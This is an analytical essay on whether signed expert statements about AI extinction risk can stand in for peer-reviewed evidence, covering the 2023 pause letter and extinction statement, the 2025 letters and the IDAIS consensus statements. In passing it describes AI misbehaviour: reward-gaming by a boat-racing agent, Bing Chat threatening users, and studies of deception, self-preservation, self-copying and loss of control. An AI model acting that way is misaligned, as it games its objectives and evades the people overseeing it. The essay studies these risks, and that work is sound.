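# Expert consensus statements on AI extinction risk as a substitute for peer-reviewed proof

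## The demand for peer-reviewed proof and the appeal to expert judgment

Since 2023, many of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence have signed public warnings that advanced AI could kill everyone or escape human control. Governments have had to decide how much weight to give these warnings when considering rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. People who oppose such rules, or want them delayed, say the rules need to be based on scientific evidence of catastrophic risk, preferably peer-reviewed. Supporters often answer that the field's leading scientists already say the risk is real.

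People who give that answer usually cite the *Statement on AI Risk* (hereafter "the extinction statement"), a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It is a consensus statement, meaning a text that a group of experts signs as their shared view, whether they negotiated its wording or somebody wrote it for them in advance.

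Sceptics replied within days. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, writing for his venture capital firm a16z, called the believers' position "non-scientific" and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" A group of academics made the demand more carefully in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), writing that evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". California politicians used similar language that year against a state AI bill. The dispute continued in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI might kill everyone. Senior scientists at Anthropic and OpenAI backed the claim, while the US Defense Department's chief technology officer dismissed it as a "doom loop" (The Next Web, *AI researchers back an extinction warning as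 the Pentagon rejects it*, 2026).

### What peer review checks

Peer review is the assessment of research by other specialists before publication. An editor or conference committee sends the manuscript to a few people who work on similar problems. These reviewers consider whether the method could answer the question, whether the conclusions follow from the results, and whether the work adds anything new. They can ask for changes or advise rejection. They seldom rerun the experiments, and they mostly take the data on trust. Passing review therefore means that the reviewers found the work sound, but its conclusion may still be false. Findings in psychology and medicine have passed review and then failed to replicate.

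Taken literally, the demand for peer-reviewed work is easy to meet. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined 81 peer-reviewed papers to identify the tacit assumptions behind talk of existential risk from AI, and they still describe the idea that AI could outgrow human control as "highly contested". Careful critics want evidence that others can check independently, and in this dispute "peer-reviewed" is mostly shorthand for that. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, whose author thinks AI risk is neither important nor tractable, says that review before publication is not always necessary and asks instead that results withstand wider scrutiny and replication. Bommasani and colleagues do not mention peer review.

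Much AI research also reaches readers before it has been reviewed. Researchers post complete manuscripts, called preprints, on public servers because a model may be obsolete by the time a journal publishes a paper about it. Companies report test results on their own models, often on the day of release. Review sometimes follows quickly. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) circulated in February 2025 and was presented at a conference in April. Journal publication can take much longer. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that took place in 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2025. A legislator who waited for the journal version would have read two-year-old opinions, formed when GPT-4 was new.

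Reviewers cannot assess some evidence because companies choose not to write it up, even as a preprint. Microsoft's Bing Chat, announced in February 2023, occasionally threatened users. Casper and colleagues recount that Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical choices behind it.

### Why nobody can test for extinction directly

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Many surveys combine it with permanent human disempowerment, which is a different outcome. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them, though sources define its scope differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026)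 holds that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Even a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction, so evidence for one is at best partial evidence for the other.

A drug trial compares people who took the drug with people who did not, but no such trial can test whether AI would cause human extinction. Running one would be irresponsible, there is no second planet to serve as a control group, and no one would survive to report a positive result. There are also no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. A record without disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986.

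Researchers can test individual parts of the argument. They can measure whether AI systems have dangerous capabilities, whether they behave in ways that would make them hard to control, and whether safeguards hold. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) divided one common version of the argument into four steps: some AI systems will soon be capable enough to pose the risk; some of these will develop goals that differ from human goals; some will seek power to achieve them; and humanity will permanently lose its own power as a result. Hadshar found strong evidence for specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its instructions but misses their purpose. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent went round in circles, crashing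 and catching fire, because that earned more points. There were conceptual arguments and formal proofs for power-seeking by misaligned systems, but no public example as of October 2023. Hadshar called the evidence as a whole "concerning but inconclusive".

For that review, Hadshar interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI. Several said that experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern and that they put more weight on conceptual arguments. Six people are a small sample, and the experimental record has grown a good deal since. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that everyone who signs a consensus statement has unpublished experimental results.

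Three years later, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 experimental studies of eight properties that would help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of them independently judged whether each study's test measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled differences by majority vote, and a single mark of "insufficient" made a study's contribution speculative, whatever its result. They rated most of the properties, and loss of control overall, "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability. The two available studies of self-copying had conflicting results. The evidence leaned against situational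 awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances.

This result is modest, and Uuk and colleagues had no obvious motive to play the risk down. Three of the six list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risk. They also chose studies partly for how influential they were, which favours striking findings. However, the systems covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Uuk and colleagues place them a generation behind the frontier.

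Their most awkward finding is that no study scored high on realism, meaning whether its results would carry over to the real world. They doubt that responsible research could ever reach that standard for the most dangerous properties. Showing with full realism that a model will spread across the internet and resist removal would require letting it try. Only an accident or a reckless laboratory could produce that grade of evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

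### The two arguments in premise form

Few people on either side spell out the whole of their reasoning. Reconstructed, the argument from missing evidence goes roughly like this:

1. Binding rules on frontier AI are costly and hard to reverse, so governments should adopt them only on strong evidence that the harm is real.
2. Strong evidence means research that other specialists have examined and can test for themselves.
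3. No such research shows that AI is likely to cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe.
4. Signatures report opinions, and opinions cannot stand in for research.
5. Therefore governments should not adopt such rules yet.

The opposing argument relies on expert judgment, the considered opinion of people with relevant knowledge, offered where direct measurement is missing or incomplete:

1. Where a danger is grave and direct evidence may come too late, governments should act on the best judgment available.
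2. Nobody can test for extinction directly, and the first clear demonstration could also be the last.
3. The best available judgment comes from the scientists who know the technology, and many of the most distinguished say that the risk is serious.
4. Precaution costs far less than the loss it guards against.
5. Therefore governments should act before proof arrives.

The argument from missing evidence assumes that inaction is the safe default, which Casper and colleagues dispute. They say the existing evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and unprecedented harms leave no record. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries also asked for more certainty before anyone acted. They propose starting with laws that require developers to produce information. The two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more transparency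 and an early-warning system, and kept their high standard of evidence for policy that commits a government heavily. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, a 2025 follow-up article by 20 scholars in *Science* dealt with how policymakers can enlarge the evidence base. The argument from missing evidence is therefore strong against a ban or a licensing regime, but very weak against a duty to publish safety tests. It also defines evidence more narrowly than policymakers commonly do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts simulation, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence alongside observed harm.

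The argument from expert judgment may prove too much. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concedes that concrete evidence might come too late, but notes that governments do not worry much about alien invasion either. One of Hadshar's interviewees had heard a similar objection from "really smart people", who said that if they accepted this sort of argument they would have to believe a lot of other crazy-sounding things. A defender has to explain why agreement among AI scientists deserves more trust than agreement among believers in some other catastrophe. Expertise in building AI systems is surely part of the explanation, but it is less clear that this expertise extends to forecasting what those systems will do to civilisation.

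Engineers accept expert judgment as evidence under certain conditions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists it among the materials for arguing that a system is safe, and judges its quality by the diversity of the experts, the transparency of their reasoning and how openly they represent uncertainty. The extinction statement has a diverse list of signatories, but it is only one sentence long, which leaves no room for reasoning or uncertainty.

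There is also some reason to doubt that more studies of current systems would settle the dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used a set of language models to break down the opinions of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk, into their premises. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on the present state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether humanity could recover from a failure. Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of the field. But if the pattern is general, a reviewed paper on what today's models do will change people's minds only to the extent that it changes what they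 expect later models to do.

### Three jobs for a statement

People who argue about expert statements often have different purposes in mind for them. A statement might be meant to prove that the risk is real, to show that the concern is not fringe, or to justify precaution before there is proof.

The statement's publishers have not always distinguished expert judgment from proof. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes the coalition of signatories as "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. That is a claim to proof, or close to it, and a list of names alone cannot support it. Someone who doubts the conclusion needs reasons, which the sentence does not give.

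The page that hosts the statement has a more modest aim. It says that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement should create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. Common knowledge means that each person knows it and knows that the others know it. Names are the right evidence for this because the claim is about who holds a view. The organisers confirmed signatories by email or personal contact. Bengio later wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that extreme risks "are not being systematically ridiculed anymore", though the statement was only partly responsible for that change.

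The case for a precautionary AI policy needs more than expert opinion. An article in Lawfare recommends a maximin strategy for AI, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, and cites the view of most AI experts that the technology poses a substantial risk of catastrophic harm. That view supplies one premise of the argument, but it does not show what a given rule would cost or whether it would work, and AI scientists have no special authority on either question. Some arguments for precaution do not depend on how many experts agree. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises one by Alex Flint, who argues that caution is prudent because highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have historically been dangerous, and the pursuit of profit is uncoordinated.

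A person can also reject a warning as proof but accept it as a reason for precaution. Davila Montenegro, a physicist, thinks there is no defensible basis for telling the public that extinction within four years is established science, but that credible mechanisms of severe harm can justify precaution even without a precise probability. The rest of the text assesses how well each kind of expert judgment, from signed letters to reviewed reports, serves these three purposes.

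## The 2023 extinction statement and other signed letters

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI was a taboo topic and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. In 2023, when he was at Cambridge, he proposed a one-sentence public statement on the subject, so that more people could agree to it than to a letter. The Center for AI Safety wrote it, and hundreds of people had signed by the time it appeared on 30 May.

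Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the organisation, wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the particular dangers or the remedies. Hendrycks thought that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. Two months earlier, another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had published a much longer letter asking for a pause in AI development, and few people at the leading laboratories had signed it. Leaving out details gave experts fewer reasons to refuse to sign, but it also meant that readers could learn less from each signature.

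The organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak more freely. It then reached several major laboratories, where some employees signed. This order suited the aim of creating common knowledge, because an engineer who would have kept quiet alone ran little risk by signing below Hinton and, at some companies, the chief executive. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. The order may also have nudged some employees into agreeing with their employers, and readers cannot tell from the list how often that happened.

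### Who signed

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day it was published. Its page has no running total, and people who cite it today usually write "hundreds". The signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India and Brazil. Confirmation by email or personal contact guarded against forgery, but people could still sign without much thought.

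The Center for AI Safety sorts the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Of the first fifty names, which include most of the famous ones, 29 have the first label and 21 the second. Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu are listed as notable figures, as are Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are listed as scientists. Twelve of the 29 scientists gave a post at a company that develops AI, so the labels roughly show who has done research in the field but not who is independent of the industry.

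Prestigious signatories also don't always have relevant expertise. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety counted three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won theirs for work on neural networks, but the third, Martin Hellman, is a cryptographer and is listed among the other notable figures. Signatories from outside AI can still have relevant expertise, because the statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, who also signed, presumably knows more about nuclear war than most computer scientists do. Hardly any signatories are experts in both AI and one of the risks it is compared with.

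Executives from Microsoft signed, but Meta's leaders did not, a gap the organisers acknowledged. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed at launch. Anyone who cites Hinton and Bengio as representing the field ought to mention him.

### What the sentence commits a signer to

The 2023 extinction statement is a single sentence of 22 words. Its first word, "mitigating," means only reducing the risk and leaves the method open. One signatory may have had safety research in mind, another a licensing system, and a third a complete halt to AI development.

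The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that some risk exists but does not specify its size, mechanism or date. A biologist who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus can sign the statement, and so can a computer scientist who fears that a system will escape control. Signatories can also disagree about whether the danger is five years away or a hundred.

The phrase "should be a global priority" makes the 2023 statement a recommendation, and no experiment can confirm that something ought to be a priority. Peer-reviewed research can address whether the risk exists and how large it is, but the statement cites none on either point. A person could endorse it while thinking extinction very unlikely. Many people would prioritize even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people, which amounts to eight million expected deaths, slightly more than the official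 toll of Covid-19.

The closing words, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", compare priorities, without claiming that a catastrophe from AI is as likely as one from nuclear weapons or would be as bad. The organisers blurred this distinction in their press release, whose headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) was more careful, noting that the statement did not specify the risks, their severity, any remedy or who should be responsible.

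At least one signatory misread the 2023 statement. Two days after it was published, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and that governments could surely spend as much effort on it as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction", and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

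Krueger, who initiated the statement, is at the opposite extreme from Schneier, though both signed the same 22 words. Krueger told the Canadian committee that superintelligent AI was about five years away without intervention, that nobody knew how to build it safely, and that getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them would be worth it if necessary.

A verified signature therefore shows that someone was willing to put their name to the view that extinction from AI deserves serious international effort. In most cases we can reasonably infer that the signer thinks the risk is real, since the statement presupposes it, and Schneier's mistake was unusual enough for him to write about it. The signature doesn't show how likely the signer thinks extinction is, why, how soon it might happen, or what governments should do about it. Signatures can still show that the concern is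 not fringe, but these gaps matter a great deal if someone offers the signatures as proof.

### The pause letter and the reasons people gave for signing it

Hendrycks wanted to avoid repeating the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter dated 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The letter's longer-term demands include new regulators, oversight of large computing facilities, and liability for harm caused by AI.

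Unlike the extinction statement, the letter has endnotes. It cites twelve works for its opening claim that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society: three papers from conference proceedings or a magazine of the field, four books, and five manuscripts that were then preprints. One of the books is by Max Tegmark, the institute's president. Several of the works have little to do with extinction. For instance, one estimates how language models will affect the labour market, and another examines ethical and social harms from such models. A sceptic can check these references, but they support the general claim of serious risk much better than any claim about human extinction. The letter's most alarming passages are questions, such as whether "we" should "risk loss of control of our civilization", so endorsing them does not commit a signer to an answer.

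The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories did not help draft the letter and learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. Somebody shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and people maliciously added names that did not belong. The institute then tightened its verification process and vouched for the names at the top of the list. It also conceded that some signatories had hedged, and that not all of them agreed with it "a hundred percent".

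For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to find out what the signatories did agree with. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, then nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, because the MIT signatories were more likely to answer. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, some through online questionnaires, and interviewed 21 people. The participants were on five continents and included retired academics, company heads and law professors.

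Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of getting a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. An anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. A large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about", in the words of one respondent whom the two students quote as typical.

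The signatories wanted to draw attention. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to slow down in a race that no company could leave on its own. Others hoped to reach regulators. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders, including people from industry, said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Baeza-Yates expected the famous names to give it public impact. All of the signatories who replied objected to the speed of AI development, but mostly because of near-term concerns: misinformation, fraud, people growing attached to chatbots, lost jobs, and the growing power of a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few whose main worry was extinction. He argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

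These findings come from an unreviewed paper for a university course, and Struckman and Kupiec say that the sample is small and biased. Three-quarters of the people they wrote to did not contribute. Those who did may have been the ones with reservations, since signatories who agreed with every word had less reason to spend half an hour on the phone. The study cannot show what share of all signatories doubted the extinction scenario, but it does show that some well-qualified people sign texts they substantially disagree with and regard this as normal. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said that people weigh up such a document and sign if it is right "on average".

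The interviewees who doubted extinction were still open to strict regulation. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us," but he and Phillip Isola of MIT both raised the idea of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. A politician who discounts the letter because its signatories did not really fear extinction would therefore misjudge what at least some of them wanted.

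It is hard to say how far this carries over to the extinction statement. The statement is only one sentence long, so signers had little room to endorse it while disagreeing with most of it, and the word "extinction" is difficult to overlook, although Schneier did overlook it. There is some overlap between the two groups, however. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, spoke to the students in April 2023 and also signed the extinction statement. In the interview he talked about specification gaming, which is a standard ingredient of the argument for extinction, but also about political manipulation and about companies that release products without the testing that a civil engineer would give a new kind of bridge. It is impossible to tell from his second signature alone which of these worries prompted it.

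### Two letters from 2025

Two campaigns in the autumn of 2025 asked for much more than the extinction statement had. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the first at a United Nations meeting in New York on 22 September, according to the French Center for AI Safety (2025), a non-profit that runs the campaign with The Future Society. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things that AI systems must never do or be used to do. It warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and could worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and human rights violations, and that AI will become harder to control. It does not mention extinction.

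The call claims that some advanced AI systems have already behaved deceptively and harmfully, which others can check. It has no references, but the organisers cite several in their FAQ, including a 2024 experiment on models that resist control and a survey in which experts gave 2027 as their median date for AI that can copy itself and spread across the internet. The organisers add that the FAQ may not reflect every signatory's views, so the Nobel laureates on the list have not vouched for this evidence. The organisers also leave open which red lines governments should draw. Their examples range from a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI to a ban on chatbots that pass for human, so two signatories could want quite different treaties.

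In the second campaign, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want its development prohibited until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Extinction appears only in an accompanying paragraph, last in a list of concerns that begins with people becoming economically obsolete.

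People who cite the extinction statement offer agreement among scientists as a reason to worry. Under the superintelligence statement's consensus condition, disagreement among scientists would be enough to keep the technology illegal, and the companies that want to build it would have to persuade those who object. The institute did not specify how anyone would establish such a consensus or whose opinion would count, which is a serious omission given how much people argue over what the 2023 signatures prove.

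Its signatories are also a different kind of group. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon alongside Hinton. More than 800 people had signed at launch, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute then opened the list to everyone and reported more than 15,000 names the same day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total at over 50,000 soon afterwards, and it now stands at 134,015. That total is evidence of public support, which is one of the statement's two conditions, but it provides very little evidence about expert opinion.

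Even this short text could be read in different ways. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* quotes one signatory who insisted that it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, although the text uses the word "prohibition". For data, the institute cited its own opinion poll, which measured what the public wants rather than the size of the risk. Only 5 percent of Americans in the poll favoured unregulated development of AI.

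| Text | Main claim | Request | Signers | Verification | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Advanced AI can pose profound risks, and its makers cannot reliably control it | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810, open to the public | Weak at first; tightened after false names appeared | Twelve works on risks and two on what GPT-4 can do |
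| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | None beyond making it a priority | More than 350 at launch, by the New York Times's count; "hundreds" since | Email or personal contact | None |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | AI brings unprecedented dangers and will become harder to control | International agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations | Staff review and a confirmation email | None in the call; several studies in the organisers' answers to questions |
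| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Superintelligence raises concerns from lost jobs to possible extinction | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | More than 800 at launch; 134,015 since | Probably the institute's usual checks, described below | The institute's own opinion poll |

The Future of Life Institute describes its usual signature checks on the page for another of its open letters. It confirms every signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each name. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public declaration. These checks offer reasonable protection against forged celebrity signatures, but for the other hundred thousand names they establish little more than that the signer had a working email address.

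The same people recur in these lists. At least thirteen of the first fifty names on the extinction statement also appear on the red lines call. The organisers advertised this overlap in their launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* (2025), which presents Hinton, Bengio, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang as "top signatories" of the earlier statement. Bengio and Russell signed all four texts. Their later signatures show that both men held to their view for more than two years and were prepared to back specific restrictions. But treating the four letters as separate bodies of opinion counts each of them four times.

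The heads of the leading AI companies were more selective. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the extinction statement, which required nothing specific of them. As of October 2025, no leader of an AI company had signed the superintelligence statement, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a guide that compares the texts. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer signed the red lines call, but the three chief executives are not among the prominent names that the organisers display. The signatures are compatible with two explanations. The executives may see a real danger but disagree with the remedies, or, as critics suggested from the start, they may have signed the extinction statement because a warning without obligations made good publicity.

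### From a list of names to a "broad consensus"

Academic authors now cite the extinction statement much as they would cite a finding. In November 2025, four members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a treaty to stop its development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), they write that there is "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, are a significant threat that should be addressed. They give one reference for this, then cite the extinction statement, which "hundreds of luminaries" had signed, followed by an estimate by Bengio and a survey of researchers.

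The extinction statement supports part of this, since many eminent people signed a sentence saying roughly that the risk of extinction should be addressed. It doesn't support the part about misalignment, which it never mentions. Someone who feared only that terrorists would misuse AI could have sincerely signed it. "In the field" is also too generous, because the organisers labelled 21 of the first fifty signatories as something other than AI scientists. And a list of people who agree doesn't show how many of their colleagues declined to sign, or would have declined if asked.

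Scher and colleagues are more careful elsewhere. In their introduction, they write that experts' assessments differ and that many put the chance of extinction at around 10%. They argue that a 10% chance is already unacceptable, so their case for a treaty does not need a consensus. They also give reasons for thinking that developers will not solve misalignment in time, though they acknowledge that they do not defend this claim in full. Readers can examine and dispute those arguments. The sentence about consensus is weaker support, but it is short and quotable, and an author can repeat it and cite the paper without checking what people signed in 2023.

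The treaty would go much further than the 22-word statement. It would prohibit anyone from training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would monitor every sizeable cluster of AI chips. By the paper's figures, OpenAI had already released a model that took about five times that much computation to train. Altman signed the extinction statement, so he is one of the "hundreds of luminaries" in the argument for a treaty that would have prohibited his company from training that model.

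## Statements negotiated at the International Dialogues on AI Safety

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), Chinese and Western scientists have met five times since October 2023, each time spending a few days writing a statement together before signing it. Most people who signed the letters of 2023 and 2025 could only accept or refuse a finished text. The IDAIS statements are longer and far more specific than the extinction statement, so readers can learn more from each signature.

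Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting, and all four signed all five statements. Bengio and Russell had already signed the pause letter and the extinction statement. Yao, a Turing Award winner, was a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Diplomats call unofficial talks of this kind "track II", and *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) counts the first two IDAIS statements among the results of such talks between China and the West.

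### How the scientists meet and write

The Safe AI Forum, which in 2024 was still a project of the research non-profit FAR.AI, runs the dialogues with different partners in each place: the Berggruen Institute in Venice, and two local research institutes in Shanghai. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' account of the first four meetings, the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. The account doesn't name the forum's funders.

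Funding has damaged such meetings before. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, discusses the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War talked about nuclear arms control. Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism.

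Fynn Heide, the third author of that guide, co-founded the Safe AI Forum. The guide gives general advice and does not record what happens at IDAIS, but it offers some idea of how an organiser thinks. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people who will "engage constructively", for example because they are keen to work with others on AI safety. They advise organisers to keep confidential who said what, to consider withholding some participants' names from the public, and to encourage a joint search for the truth instead of a negotiation. If the main group is deadlocked, they suggest, smaller working groups may find a position that everyone can share. They also expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than Americans do, which may limit what the Chinese participants can say.

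This is sensible advice for getting rivals to talk, but a meeting run this way is a poor measure of scientific opinion, because the people who sign differ from those who do not (a selection effect). A researcher who thinks the danger is imaginary would be a poor choice of participant by these criteria, so the organisers have probably filtered out the strongest disagreement before drafting begins.

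The participants write their statements quickly. The organisers recount in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that participants in Beijing finished a statement on the first day and presented it on the second to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.ai. In Venice, participants spent the first half of a three-day meeting on the text and then showed it to policy experts and former heads of state, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The organisers publish the final text and the signatories' names, but not drafts or a record of objections.

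### From existential risk to red lines

The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit of 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a partner in the event, reproduced the group's statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The nineteen signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". Existential risk is a broader term than extinction and usually includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The signatories based their conclusion on several dangers combined: terrorists might use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, future systems might escape human control, and even well-behaved systems might destabilise or disempower existing institutions.

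The signatories asked governments to register the most capable models, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They also called for red lines, with the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, and said developers should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The group did not draw any red lines until the Beijing meeting in March 2024. The signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five. No AI system should:

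- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to "unduly increase its power and influence";
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

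The Beijing statement still refers to "catastrophic or even existential risks", but it also lists specific behaviours that researchers can at least begin to test for. For example, they can give a model the means to copy itself and see whether it succeeds. Other tests are harder to settle because the wording leaves open how much power is undue, or how often a system must mislead people before it does so "consistently", so scientists with very different views on these questions could all sign the statement.

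Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing text. Their signatures are more informative than those of the Western chief executives who signed a sentence without obligations, because the Beijing demands would have constrained Zhipu and ByteDance. However, neither Zhang nor Li made a binding commitment.

In September 2024, the participants met in Venice and discussed how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) dropped the word "existential" and warned instead of "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". It proposed that national safety authorities prepare for emergencies together through an international body. The authorities would register models, report incidents, plan for severe ones, and agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger action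 ("tripwires"). Governments and philanthropists would fund research into ways to verify safety claims made by developers and perhaps by other states.

### Who has to prove what

The third Venice proposal places the burden of proof on developers rather than on those who warn of the risk. The signatories wrote that developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing.

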